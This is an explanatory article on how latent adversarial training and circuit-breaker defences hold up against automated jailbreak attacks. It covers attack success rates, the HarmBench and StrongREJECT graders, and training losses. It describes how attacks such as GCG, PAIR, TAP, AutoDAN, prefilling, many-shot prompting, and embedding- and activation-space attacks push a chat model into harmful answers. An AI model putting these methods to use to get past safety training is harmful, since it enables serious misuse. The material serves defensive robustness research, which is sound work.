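# How latent-adversarially trained and circuit-breaker chat models fare against automated jailbreak attacks not used in training

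## What are automated jailbreak attacks, and how is their success measured?

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware or planning a fraud. A jailbreak attack is an input, or a change to a model's inputs, meant to make the model answer such a request anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Researchers later built programs that search for jailbreaks. Some try out strings of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), while others use a second language model to rephrase the request until the target complies. Automation lets anyone with the program test a new model on a new list of requests and count how often the attack works.

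Two methods from 2024 harden a chat model against automated jailbreak attacks by training on its hidden activations, the vectors that the model computes between reading its input and choosing the next token. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave well while an adversary disturbs those activations. Representation rerouting (RR), better known as the circuit-breaker method, pushes the activations that lead to harmful text away from their original direction. Their developers reported that the hardened models resist attacks not used in training. Checking that claim requires knowing how the attacks differ and how testers calculate a success rate from the model's answers.

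### Refusal training and its weakness

Developers usually teach chat models to decline harmful requests through refusal training. Human annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, and developers then fine-tune the model (continue its training on a smaller, chosen dataset) towards the safe ones. Robustness researchers often use a more direct version, in which they pair each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then train the model to make the refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable.

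Refusal training appears to leave harmful knowledge in place. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, draw on earlier work in interpretability and model editing to argue that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe the same weakness in terms of internal states, saying that refusal training steers the model into a refusal state but leaves the harmful states reachable by any input that bypasses the training.

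A language model produces its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so the opening words constrain the rest. If the answer begins with agreement, the most likely continuation is what the user requested. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this to build an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They decided against searching for an input that yields one particular harmful answer, partly because a request has many acceptable answers and the model may be more likely to produce a different one. Forcing only a compliant-sounding opening was enough. This opening is called the affirmative target, and many automated attacks aim for it.

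One obvious defence is adversarial training, which means generating attacks while training the model and teaching it to refuse them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this with the 2023 attack GCG and named the resulting model R2D2. GCG succeeded on 69.5 per cent of test requests against Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without the adversarial training, and on 5.5 per cent against R2D2. The gain was much smaller against attacks that work differently. The success rate of TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the request, fell only from 66.5 to 60.8 per cent, and that of the related attack PAIR fell from 58.8 to 48.0 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training against a few attacks may not be enough to protect a model from others.

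Attackers choose their methods after developers finish training a model, so developers care about held-out attacks, meaning attacks whose method the developers used neither to train the model nor to choose its settings. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as a way to avoid having to respond to each new attack. They reasoned that many inputs might elicit harmful text, but a defence that acts on the internal processes producing that text need not anticipate them all.

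### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields an answer that a grader judges harmful. Lower is better for the defender. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour y, an attack g and a target model f:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

For each behaviour, the attack generates one or more test cases, and the model answers each with a fixed number of tokens. A classifier or language model then judges whether each answer exhibits the behaviour. The attack success rate that papers report is the percentage of answers that do, averaged over all the behaviours on a list. For example, an attack that generates one test case for each of 200 requests and draws 90 harmful answers scores 45 per cent.

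Some attacks get several tries at each request, and testers then tend to count differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version, for n requests and at most K answers to each, as

ASR(J, K) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ Kᵢ]

where J is the grader, yᵢₜ is the model's answer to request qᵢ on try t, and Kᵢ is the number of tries actually made, which can fall short of K if the attack stops at its first success. The bracket equals 1 if any try succeeded. This is a fraction of requests, not of answers, so a model that refuses nearly every time can still show a high ASR.

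*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, which depends on the attacker's resources, the kinds of request and the definition of harm. It sets two conditions for comparing ASRs. First, the underlying probabilities must be of the same sort. Jailbreak papers often do something close to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Second, the grader and the request list must capture the harm that the testers have in mind. A grader could apply its definition of harm without error and still fail this condition, for example if the definition covered any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

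### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Many of the figures for hardened models come from the HarmBench benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it, counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Nobody had standardised the length at which testers cut off the model's answer, which could by itself change the ASR by up to 30 per cent under the simple graders then in use. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens and has the model always choose its most likely next token, so that its answers don't vary by chance.

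It also supplies a fixed list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 built around images. The text behaviours consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests that come with a supporting passage, and 100 requests for copyrighted material. The benchmark's rules reserve 410 of the 510 behaviours for testing and forbid tuning an attack or a defence on them. The benchmark includes implementations of 18 attacks so that defenders can all run the same suite.

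For the last component, the grader, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on a large collection of answers. Its verdicts matched human labels in 93.2 per cent of cases, against about 70 per cent for the older practice of searching the answer for stock refusal phrases. The classifier counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly attempts the behaviour, even if the attempt is poor, so a keylogger that does not run still counts. The benchmark uses this rule because it is meant to measure the strength of a model's safeguards separately from its competence.

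StrongREJECT, the other grader that matters here, takes competence into account. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began from a suspicion that many reported successes were hollow. They tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers, and their grader is a language model that works from a written rubric. It records whether the model refused (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

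score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Because scores fall on a scale, calculating a success rate requires a cut-off, and Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5. Souly and colleagues also released a small model, fine-tuned on the rubric's scores, for researchers who prefer to run a grader on their own hardware.

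On 1,361 answers, scored from 0 to 1, the rubric differed from the median score of five human raters by 0.077 on average, and the small model by 0.084. The average error was 0.090 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.580 for matching refusal phrases. The rubric, the small model and HarmBench's classifier therefore agree with human raters about equally well overall, though they can disagree with each other on particular kinds of answer.

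Zou and colleagues graded the circuit-breaker models with HarmBench's classifier and checked its judgements by hand. Sheshadri and colleagues graded the latent-adversarially trained models with a StrongREJECT grader running on GPT-4o and put the HarmBench results in an appendix. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### The attacks

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. Someone with chat access can only type messages and read the replies. Some interfaces also let the user write the start of the model's answer. Someone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can compute any quantity inside the model and alter its internal workings as it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this.

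GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the weights. It appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and searches for the string that makes the affirmative target most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −log p(affirmative target | request + string)

At each step, the program uses the gradient, which estimates how changing a token would affect the loss, to find promising replacements at every position in the string. It then computes the exact loss for a random batch of them and keeps the best. The search is slow, taking about 20 minutes for one test case on a seven-billion-parameter model according to Mazeika and colleagues, but the strings it finds can also work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on small open models and reported success rates of up to 84 per cent with them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without access to those models' weights, but only 2.1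 per cent on Claude.

AutoPrompt, an older method, also needs the model's weights and uses the same kind of gradient to lower the same loss. It picks one position in the string before testing replacements there, whereas GCG considers every position at once. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna, an open chat model, output given harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded with 88 per cent of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25 per cent.

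PAIR and TAP need only chat access to the target model. In PAIR, a second language model writes a version of the request, reads the target's reply and a judge's score for it, and revises the request until the judge rates the attack a success or the process reaches a set limit. TAP does the same kind of rewriting but explores several lines of revision as a tree. The resulting prompts are ordinary prose, and the search is guided by the judge's score for the whole reply instead of the probability that the reply starts with a fixed opening. A transfer version, TAP-T, develops its prompts against GPT-4 and reuses them unchanged on other models.

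AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote and improves them by evolutionary search, recombining and mutating the better ones. It ranks candidates by how probable they make the affirmative target response, so it needs the model's probabilities as well as its replies, which in practice limits it to open models. Its success rate varies widely between models. In HarmBench's tests it succeeded on 66.0 per cent of requests against Vicuna 7B and on 0.5 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat. A low AutoDAN score for a hardened model is therefore weak evidence that the hardening worked, unless the same model was vulnerable beforehand.

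In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes a compliant opening to the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack relies on the difficulty of reversing course once a harmful answer has begun. It requires no search, only control over how the answer starts, so it can be used on any open-weight model. In 2024, some commercial services, including Claude, also let ordinary developers prefill answers.

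Many-shot prompting fills the input with many example exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then places the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attacker needs only chat access to a model that accepts long inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar but shorter attack with 20 example pairs. It succeeded on 44 per cent of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2, as scored by their StrongREJECT-style grader.

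Embedding-space attacks require access to the model's weights. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and these attacks optimise the vectors directly towards the affirmative target, without requiring them to match real tokens. A chat user could not send such an input. Zou, Phan and colleagues call this threat model unrealistically strong and include it to approximate the worst an attacker could do.

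Activation-space attacks also need the model's weights, and they change its hidden activations. In representation engineering (RepE), the attacker finds a direction in these activations that corresponds to refusing, then adds or subtracts it while the model answers to make refusal less likely. The user's request can stay unchanged.

| Access needed | Optimises an affirmative target | Does not optimise one |
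|---|---|---|
| Chat only | GCG strings computed on another model | PAIR, TAP, many-shot prompting |
| Control of the answer's start | none | Prefilling (supplies the opening outright) |
| Model weights | GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, embedding-space attacks | Activation-space attacks |

Sheshadri and colleagues combined many-shot prompting with GCG in their tests, so their version belongs with the attacks that need access to the model's weights. Attacks that share both an objective and a search method form an attack family, and the clearest example in the table is GCG and AutoPrompt. R2D2's results show why this grouping matters. AutoPrompt, which was not used in R2D2's training, succeeded against the model on 5.5 per cent of requests, the same rate as GCG.

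## What does each model see in training?

R2D2 withstood the attack used in its training far better than attacks that search in other ways, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the developers trained on. R2D2, the LAT models and the circuit-breaker models all learned from examples of harmful text, mixed with ordinary conversations to keep them useful. With the harmful examples, R2D2's training attacks the text of the request, LAT attacks the model's activations, and circuit-breaker training (RR) uses no attack.

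### R2D2: training against GCG strings

To train R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 test cases, because running GCG from scratch on every training example would have taken far too long. Each case pairs an attacked request with its affirmative target. At each training step, the program draws eight cases from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. The improved strings go back into the pool, so later training steps start from partly optimised attacks. Every 50 training steps, the program resets 20 per cent of the pool to keep the strings varied.

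Each update lowers the sum of three losses:

L_away = −log(1 − p(affirmative target | attacked request))

L_toward = −log p(fixed refusal | attacked request)

L_SFT = −log p(answer | ordinary request)

GCG raises the probability of the affirmative target, and the away loss trains the model to lower it. The toward loss trains the model to give one fixed refusal instead. The last loss is for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. Without this loss, the model tends to learn to refuse everything.

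Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no chat training, for 500 steps. This took 16 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

Two later papers report success rates for "R2D2", but the name refers to a different model in each. Zou and colleagues compared the original R2D2 with versions of Mistral 7B Instruct v2, which has the same architecture but different chat training. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the R2D2 recipe to Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refused plain harmful requests.

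### Embedding-space adversarial training

GCG is slow because it has to run the model on hundreds of candidate strings at every step. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) avoids this search by training against attacks on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. An embedding can change by any small amount, so the attack can follow the gradient directly.

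For a harmful request with token embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ), the attack adds a vector δᵢ to each embedding. No δᵢ may be longer than a bound ε. The program starts from some δ and repeatedly takes a small step that makes the harmful answer ŷ more probable:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each gradient component is positive or negative. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten such steps. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they set ε to 0.05 times the average length of the model's embedding vectors.

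Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) teaches the model to answer perturbed harmful requests with a short apology and makes the harmful answers less probable. A utility loss on UltraChat preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Training used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, and the harmful requests came from the adversarial-training data that accompany HarmBench.

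Xhonneux and colleagues minimised an away loss, log p(ŷ | x + δ), that falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this term dominated the others, and the models stopped answering harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off beyond which lowering the loss further has almost no effect. Mazeika's version, −log(1 − p), needs no cut-off because it can't fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and got a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness, but Sheshadri and colleagues later used it successfully. Which version works better seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

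CAT needs far less computation than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward passes, which compute the model's predictions, and backward passes, which compute gradients. One update of a GCG string in R2D2 needed 2,570 passes, against 20 for one embedding attack in CAT. They estimated about 166 million passes for the full R2D2 training run and 234,000 for CAT. Their R2D2 estimate assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 harmful cases each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight cases, so the true gap may be smaller. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), which starts from the same combination of adversarial and utility losses, still argues for the method on the grounds that it needs less computation.

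### From untargeted to targeted latent attacks

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. The version for chat models grew out of *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which drew on earlier work with image models and on proposals by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. Casper and colleagues wanted to fix failures that developers had not found. An embedding attack changes the representations of individual words, but activations further into the network represent more abstract features of the text. They hypothesised that an attack on those features could trigger a failure even if nobody knew which input would.

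The method splits the model into two parts. The feature extractor f turns the text x into activations at some layer, and the remainder g turns those activations into predictions. The whole model is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training changes x. LAT adds a perturbation δ to f(x):

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The model's weights are θ, the desired answer to xᵢ is yᵢ, and L measures how badly the model predicts that answer. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the bound that increases L the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite that perturbation. Training alternates between the two halves of this min-max objective.

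Casper and colleagues perturbed a model's activations during training, though they did not assume that a real attacker could reach them. Some perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible input, so the training covers more cases than an attacker could cause by typing. They hoped these would include the failures an attacker could cause. In Llama 2 7B Chat, they perturbed only the fourth of 32 layers. They tested the method against trojans (hidden behaviours planted through a model's training data) and new kinds of attack on classifiers, but not against jailbreaks. They left attacks aimed at a specific harmful output to future work.

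Their version is untargeted, since the perturbation only has to make the desired answer less likely. For a refusal, many perturbations would achieve this by making the model produce nonsense, which is not what a jailbreaker is after. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version, in which the perturbation has to make one particular harmful answer ỹᵢ likely:

δᵢ* = argmin over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ)

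The weights then change so that the model gives the desired answer yᵢ under this perturbation. The two steps no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, but they still conflict because the model can't both refuse a request and answer it harmfully. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions on Llama 3, the untargeted one did much worse against prefilling and GCG and about as well or slightly worse against most other attacks, but it reduced general performance less.

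### The LAT losses

Each harmful training example has three parts: a request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. With the perturbation in place, write p(r) and p(c) for the probabilities that the model gives the harmful answer and the refusal. The attack minimises

L_attack = −log p(r) − log(1 − p(c))

and the model's weights change to minimise

L_defence = −log p(c) − log(1 − p(r))

In latent adversarial training, the attack and the model use the same loss with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped. The attack raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers the probability of the refusal, whereas Xhonneux's embedding attack only raises the probability of the harmful answer.

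Suppose a perturbation makes the model refuse with probability 0.2 and give the harmful answer with probability 0.6. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) With natural logarithms, the defence loss is 1.61 + 0.92 = 2.53, which is high, so the weights change substantially. If training raises the probability of refusal to 0.9 and lowers that of the harmful answer to 0.05 under the same perturbation, the defence loss falls to 0.16. The attack loss rises from 0.73 to 5.30, so the program has to search for a different perturbation.

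The program uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that lowers the attack loss. After each step, it checks the perturbation's length. If the length exceeds ε, the program shrinks the perturbation to length ε without changing its direction. For example, if ε is 1 and a step lands on (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, the program moves the perturbation back to (0.6, 0.8). Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying a range of values.

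They perturbed the residual stream, the running sum of activations passed from layer to layer, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They limited the perturbation at each layer separately and optimised all four together. They had found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and chose four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb.

Training perturbs activations only at the prompt's token positions. For the same request, the attack uses a harmful answer and the defence uses a refusal, so a perturbation at the position of a word in the harmful answer would have no counterpart in the refusal. Activations at the answer's positions still change, but only because the prompt's activations were perturbed.

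A third loss protects ordinary behaviour, and the program always calculates it without any perturbation. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues used the same fine-tuning loss on UltraChat as R2D2, which trains the model to reproduce the answers in the data set. For Llama 3 they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

L_benign = Σᵢ KL[ p_original(yᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ p_new(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

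This loss keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the original. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it works better when the model can already write better responses than those in the conversations it would otherwise learn to imitate.

### The LAT training data

Sheshadri and colleagues had Mistral 7B write harmful requests based on examples from AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that accompanied GCG in 2023. They kept requests of intermediate length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group for variety. Zephyr 7B, which its developers had trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers. Llama 2 7B Chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. The LAT models learn refusals written for the individual requests, whereas R2D2 and CAT each learn one stock refusal.

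No jailbreak prompt appears in these data. The requests are plain, and the only attacks during training are the perturbations that the program calculates.

RT-EAT-LAT is named for the three parts of its training. RT is refusal training with the toward and away losses and no attack. EAT adds embedding-space adversarial training, following Xhonneux and colleagues. LAT adds the perturbations at the four hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained RT and RT-EAT separately on Llama 2 to measure what each addition contributed. RT-EAT and RT-EAT-LAT each needed about nine times as many passes as RT, and their R2D2 model needed about 6,558 times as many.

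Sheshadri and colleagues report that the results of LAT were sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, and that combining LAT with R2D2 made training unstable.

### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to work regardless of which prompt produced the harmful text, so RR training involves no search for attacks. The model reads harmful text while training changes its activations.

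The algorithm keeps two copies of the model. One is frozen. The other has low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that add a correction to the model's original weights, and only the adapters change. At each step, the program gives both copies a batch of harmful text x_s from the circuit breaker set and a batch of harmless text x_r from the retain set. It then compares their activations, writing rep(x) for the activations of the original model and rep′(x) for those of the adapted one:

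L_s = ReLU( cos( rep(x_s), rep′(x_s) ) )

L_r = ‖ rep(x_r) − rep′(x_r) ‖₂

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The rerouting loss L_s is therefore smallest when the adapted model's activations on harmful text are at an angle of at least 90 degrees to the original model's. The retain loss L_r is the Euclidean distance between the two models' activations on harmless text.

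Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that a piece of text produces the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, in the original model. The table gives both losses for some activations that the adapted model might produce.

| Adapted model's activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
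| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.47 |
| (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

If the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 4), doubling its length leaves the rerouting loss unchanged, because only the direction matters. Turning it to (5, 0) lowers the loss to (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. At (4, −3) it is at right angles to the original and the loss is zero. Turning it further brings no gain, because the ReLU keeps the loss from going below zero. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a vast number of directions are at right angles to the original. The rerouting loss does not determine which of these directions the activation ends up in, or what the model outputs afterwards. A model that has just started a harmful answer may break off into a refusal or into incoherent text. For harmless text, any change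 to the activation raises the loss, including a change of length alone.

The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change over the T steps of training:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T

Nearly all the weight is on rerouting at the start, but the two weights are equal by the last step. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps with α = 10 for Llama 3, so the rerouting weight c_s falls from about 10 to 5 while the retain weight c_r rises from about 0 to 5. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5. If the activation for a harmful text had turned from (3, 4) to (5, 0), and that for a harmless text had moved from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the total loss would be 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 1 = 7.0.

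Mistral was trained with α = 5. Both models used a batch size of 16, with the rerouting loss applied to the activations at layers 10 and 20. The adapters were in all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20, so the layers above 20 kept their original weights. The rerouting loss covers both the user's and the assistant's words in the harmful examples, whereas LAT perturbs only the prompt. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

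Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activations towards a random direction, as an earlier method for removing knowledge from models did. On Llama 3, two versions of this failed to converge, and a third converged but gave a less robust model. On Mistral, the random directions gave stronger protection but reduced capability somewhat. The cosine loss offered the best balance across the two models and does not require choosing a target direction.

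### The circuit-breaker data

The circuit breaker set consists of short harmful requests with harmful answers. The developers generated it by giving an uncensored language model some examples and a wide range of categories.

They then compared each example with the plain requests in HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing, and removed any with a BLEU score above 0.3. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter removes near-copies of the test requests but can't detect a paraphrase. For example, "Write a threatening letter to a neighbour" and "Draft a note that will frighten the person next door" ask for almost the same thing but share only the word "a". The training set may therefore still contain examples on the same subjects as the test.

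The retain set contains UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a set of prompts for checking whether a model refuses too much.

Zou and colleagues made two adjustments for Llama 3 because it already refused most harmful requests. A harmful request put the model into a state of refusal, even when a harmful answer followed in the training text, so the activations they wanted to reroute might never appear. They removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve the model's existing refusal behavior. Leaving out these refusals made the model more robust but less capable, while keeping the request in every example made it less robust. Mistral 7B Instruct v2 had little refusal training, and they made neither adjustment for it.

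Neither data set contained jailbreak prompts. However, Zou and colleagues chose their hyperparameters (values set by hand, such as α) using ready-made jailbreak cases from HarmBench's validation requests. This affects which attacks count as held-out for the circuit-breaker models.

### The released models

| Model | Starting point | What the training attacks or changes | How it keeps ordinary behaviour |
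|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B base | Requests with GCG strings | Fine-tuning on UltraChat |
| RT-EAT-LAT (Llama 2) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Embeddings and four hidden layers, at prompt positions | Fine-tuning on UltraChat |
| RT-EAT-LAT (Llama 3) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Embeddings and four hidden layers, at prompt positions | Staying close to the original's predictions |
| RR (Mistral) | Mistral 7B Instruct v2 | Activations on harmful text at layers 10 and 20 | Staying close to the original's activations |
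| RR (Llama 3) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Activations on harmful text at layers 10 and 20 | Staying close to the original's activations |
| Cygnet | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR and other, unspecified methods | Not published |

Llama 3 8B Instruct is the only starting model the two methods share, so it offers the fairest comparison. Hardened versions from both methods are available to download. Gray Swan AI, where several of the circuit-breaker method's developers worked, published the circuit-breaker model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*. Sheshadri and colleagues published the LAT robust refusal model, *robust-llama3-8b-instruct*.

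The same group also released *LLM-LAT/llama3-8b-instruct-rt-jailbreak-robust3* as an adapter file, which users load on top of Meta's original weights. Its name refers to refusal training but does not specify which attacks the training included. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged their published results over three training runs with different random seeds, so results from a single downloaded model are unlikely to match those figures exactly.

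Cygnet is a separate model that Zou and colleagues built by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling a model's activations. They published its test results but not the data, losses or layers used in its training. Its scores suggest that the other methods contributed a good deal. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational ability out of 10, the original Llama 3 scored 8.05, the RR version 8.00 and Cygnet 8.21. The three models averaged 68.8, 68.3 and 71.9 respectively on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. RR's retain loss is meant to preserve what a model can already do, so it probably did not cause Cygnet's improvement. The other methods may also have contributed to Cygnet's robustness, so its results are weak evidence about RR on its own.

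## Which test attacks were really unseen?

Neither LAT nor RR trains on jailbreak prompts, so every attack in their developers' tests was new to the models in at least one sense. Zou and colleagues describe all the attacks they tested as unseen, and Casper and colleagues write of defending against "held-out classes of adversarial attacks". But training can prepare a model for an attack without including any of its prompts. If a model has practised resisting the same objective as an attack, or breaking off at the same point in an answer, the attack's low success rate is weak evidence that the model will resist other kinds of attack.

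### Four meanings of "unseen"

An attack's prompts are unseen if the training text contained nothing like them. By this definition, every attack's prompts are unseen for LAT and RR, and all except GCG's are unseen for R2D2. The GCG strings used to test R2D2 are new, because GCG optimises them against the finished model, but R2D2 was trained on strings made by the same method.

An attack's objective is unseen if the model was never trained against the result the attack seeks. GCG, AutoPrompt and AutoDAN all search for an input that makes the affirmative target probable. A model trained to keep compliant answers improbable under attack has therefore been trained against that objective, whatever the inputs look like. PAIR instead seeks a high score from a judge that rates the whole reply, and none of the three training recipes uses such a score.

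An attack's state is unseen if training never put the model in the internal condition that the attack creates. A model that has just read a blunt request is in a different condition from one that is two sentences into a harmful answer. Prefilling creates the second condition directly, but training can also create it if the training set includes harmful answers that the model processes.

An attack is unseen in tuning if the developers did not look at its results when they chose hyperparameters such as RR's α or LAT's perturbation bound ε. A developer who tries five settings and keeps the one that best resists an attack has tuned on that attack, even if the model never trained on it.

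An attack is usually called held out if its prompts were not used in training and the defense was not tuned against it. Such an attack can still share an objective with the training or produce internal states that the training covered.

Apart from the attack, the harmful request itself may be of a kind the model saw in training. Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each, and tested every model on all six, averaging over six attacks. Each model resisted best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalized better to the others than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The full circuit breaker training set covers a wide range of categories, so the published tests mostly combine new attacks with familiar categories of harm.

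### How the attacks overlap with the training

The table lists what each attack shares with each model's training, as inferred from the training recipes rather than measured. Any successful attack ends with the model writing harmful text, and both LAT and RR train on harmful text in some form. The table therefore counts that state as shared only if the attack itself supplies harmful text or the start of a compliant answer.

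| Attack | R2D2 | RT-EAT-LAT | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Prompts and objective | Objective | None |
| AutoPrompt | Objective, with a similar search | Objective | None |
| AutoDAN | Objective | Objective | None |
| Embedding-space attack | Objective | Objective, with a similar search | None |
| Prefilling | Opening words only | State | State |
| Many-shot prompting | None, unless combined with GCG | None, unless combined with GCG | State, in part |
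| Activation-space attack (RepE) | None | Disturbed activations | None |
| PAIR and TAP-T | None | None | None |
| Human-written jailbreaks | None | None | None |
| Translated requests | None | None | None |

RR's developers expect it to work against every attack, including those marked "None", because they think any successful attack has to pass through the same harmful state. Whether different attacks do is an empirical question. Prefilling is the weakest test of this, because the training text already has the same form as the attack.

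Only GCG, PAIR, prefilling and plain requests appear in both developers' tests, so a comparison of the two methods based on the developers' own figures can use only those four.

### GCG and the embedding adversary

GCG is arguably an unseen attack for RT-EAT-LAT. The model never trained on a GCG string, and the embedding adversary used in its training only shifts the vectors of tokens already in the request, each by no more than a small bound. GCG appends new tokens to the unchanged request, so its inputs lie well outside the region that the adversary explored.

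The argument against counting GCG as unseen is that its search optimises for something close to what the training adversaries optimise for. GCG raises the probability of a compliant opening. The embedding adversary raises the probability of a harmful answer, which usually starts with a compliant opening because it was written by Zephyr, a model trained to be helpful. Each training step then pushes that probability back down. The latent adversary at the four hidden layers also raises the probability of the harmful answer, and it lowers the probability of the refusal.

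The comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT by Sheshadri and colleagues supports the case against counting GCG and prefilling as unseen. The untargeted version fell furthest behind the targeted one on GCG, which forces a compliant opening, and on prefilling, which supplies one. We would expect this if targeted training had prepared the model for those attacks. AutoPrompt fits this explanation less well, because it minimises the same loss as GCG but the untargeted version did not fall far behind on it.

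On Llama 3, refusal training with no adversary reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 3.9 per cent, so the embedding and latent attacks used to train RT-EAT-LAT can explain only a small part of its improvement. GCG is best treated as a near attack for RT-EAT-LAT, because its prompts were unseen but its objective was similar to the one used in training.

GCG is further from RR's training, which includes no adversary and no affirmative target. RR takes effect later, if GCG's string forces the affirmative opening and the model begins to write harmful text. The same is true of the embedding-space attack in Zou and colleagues' tests.

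### Prefilling

A prefilled input has the same structure as most of RR's training examples: a harmful request followed by the start of an answer. Zou and colleagues removed the request from some of the Llama 3 examples to get past the model's refusal mechanism, which is also how prefilling works.

They also measured when the trained change takes effect by giving the original and circuit-breaker versions of Llama 3 the same prefilled harmful answer and computing the cosine similarity between the two models' activations. From layer 10 upwards, the similarity began to change sharply while the models were still processing the prefilled text, so that text was enough to trigger the rerouting. Prefilling is therefore a near attack for RR, although RR's developers list it as unseen.

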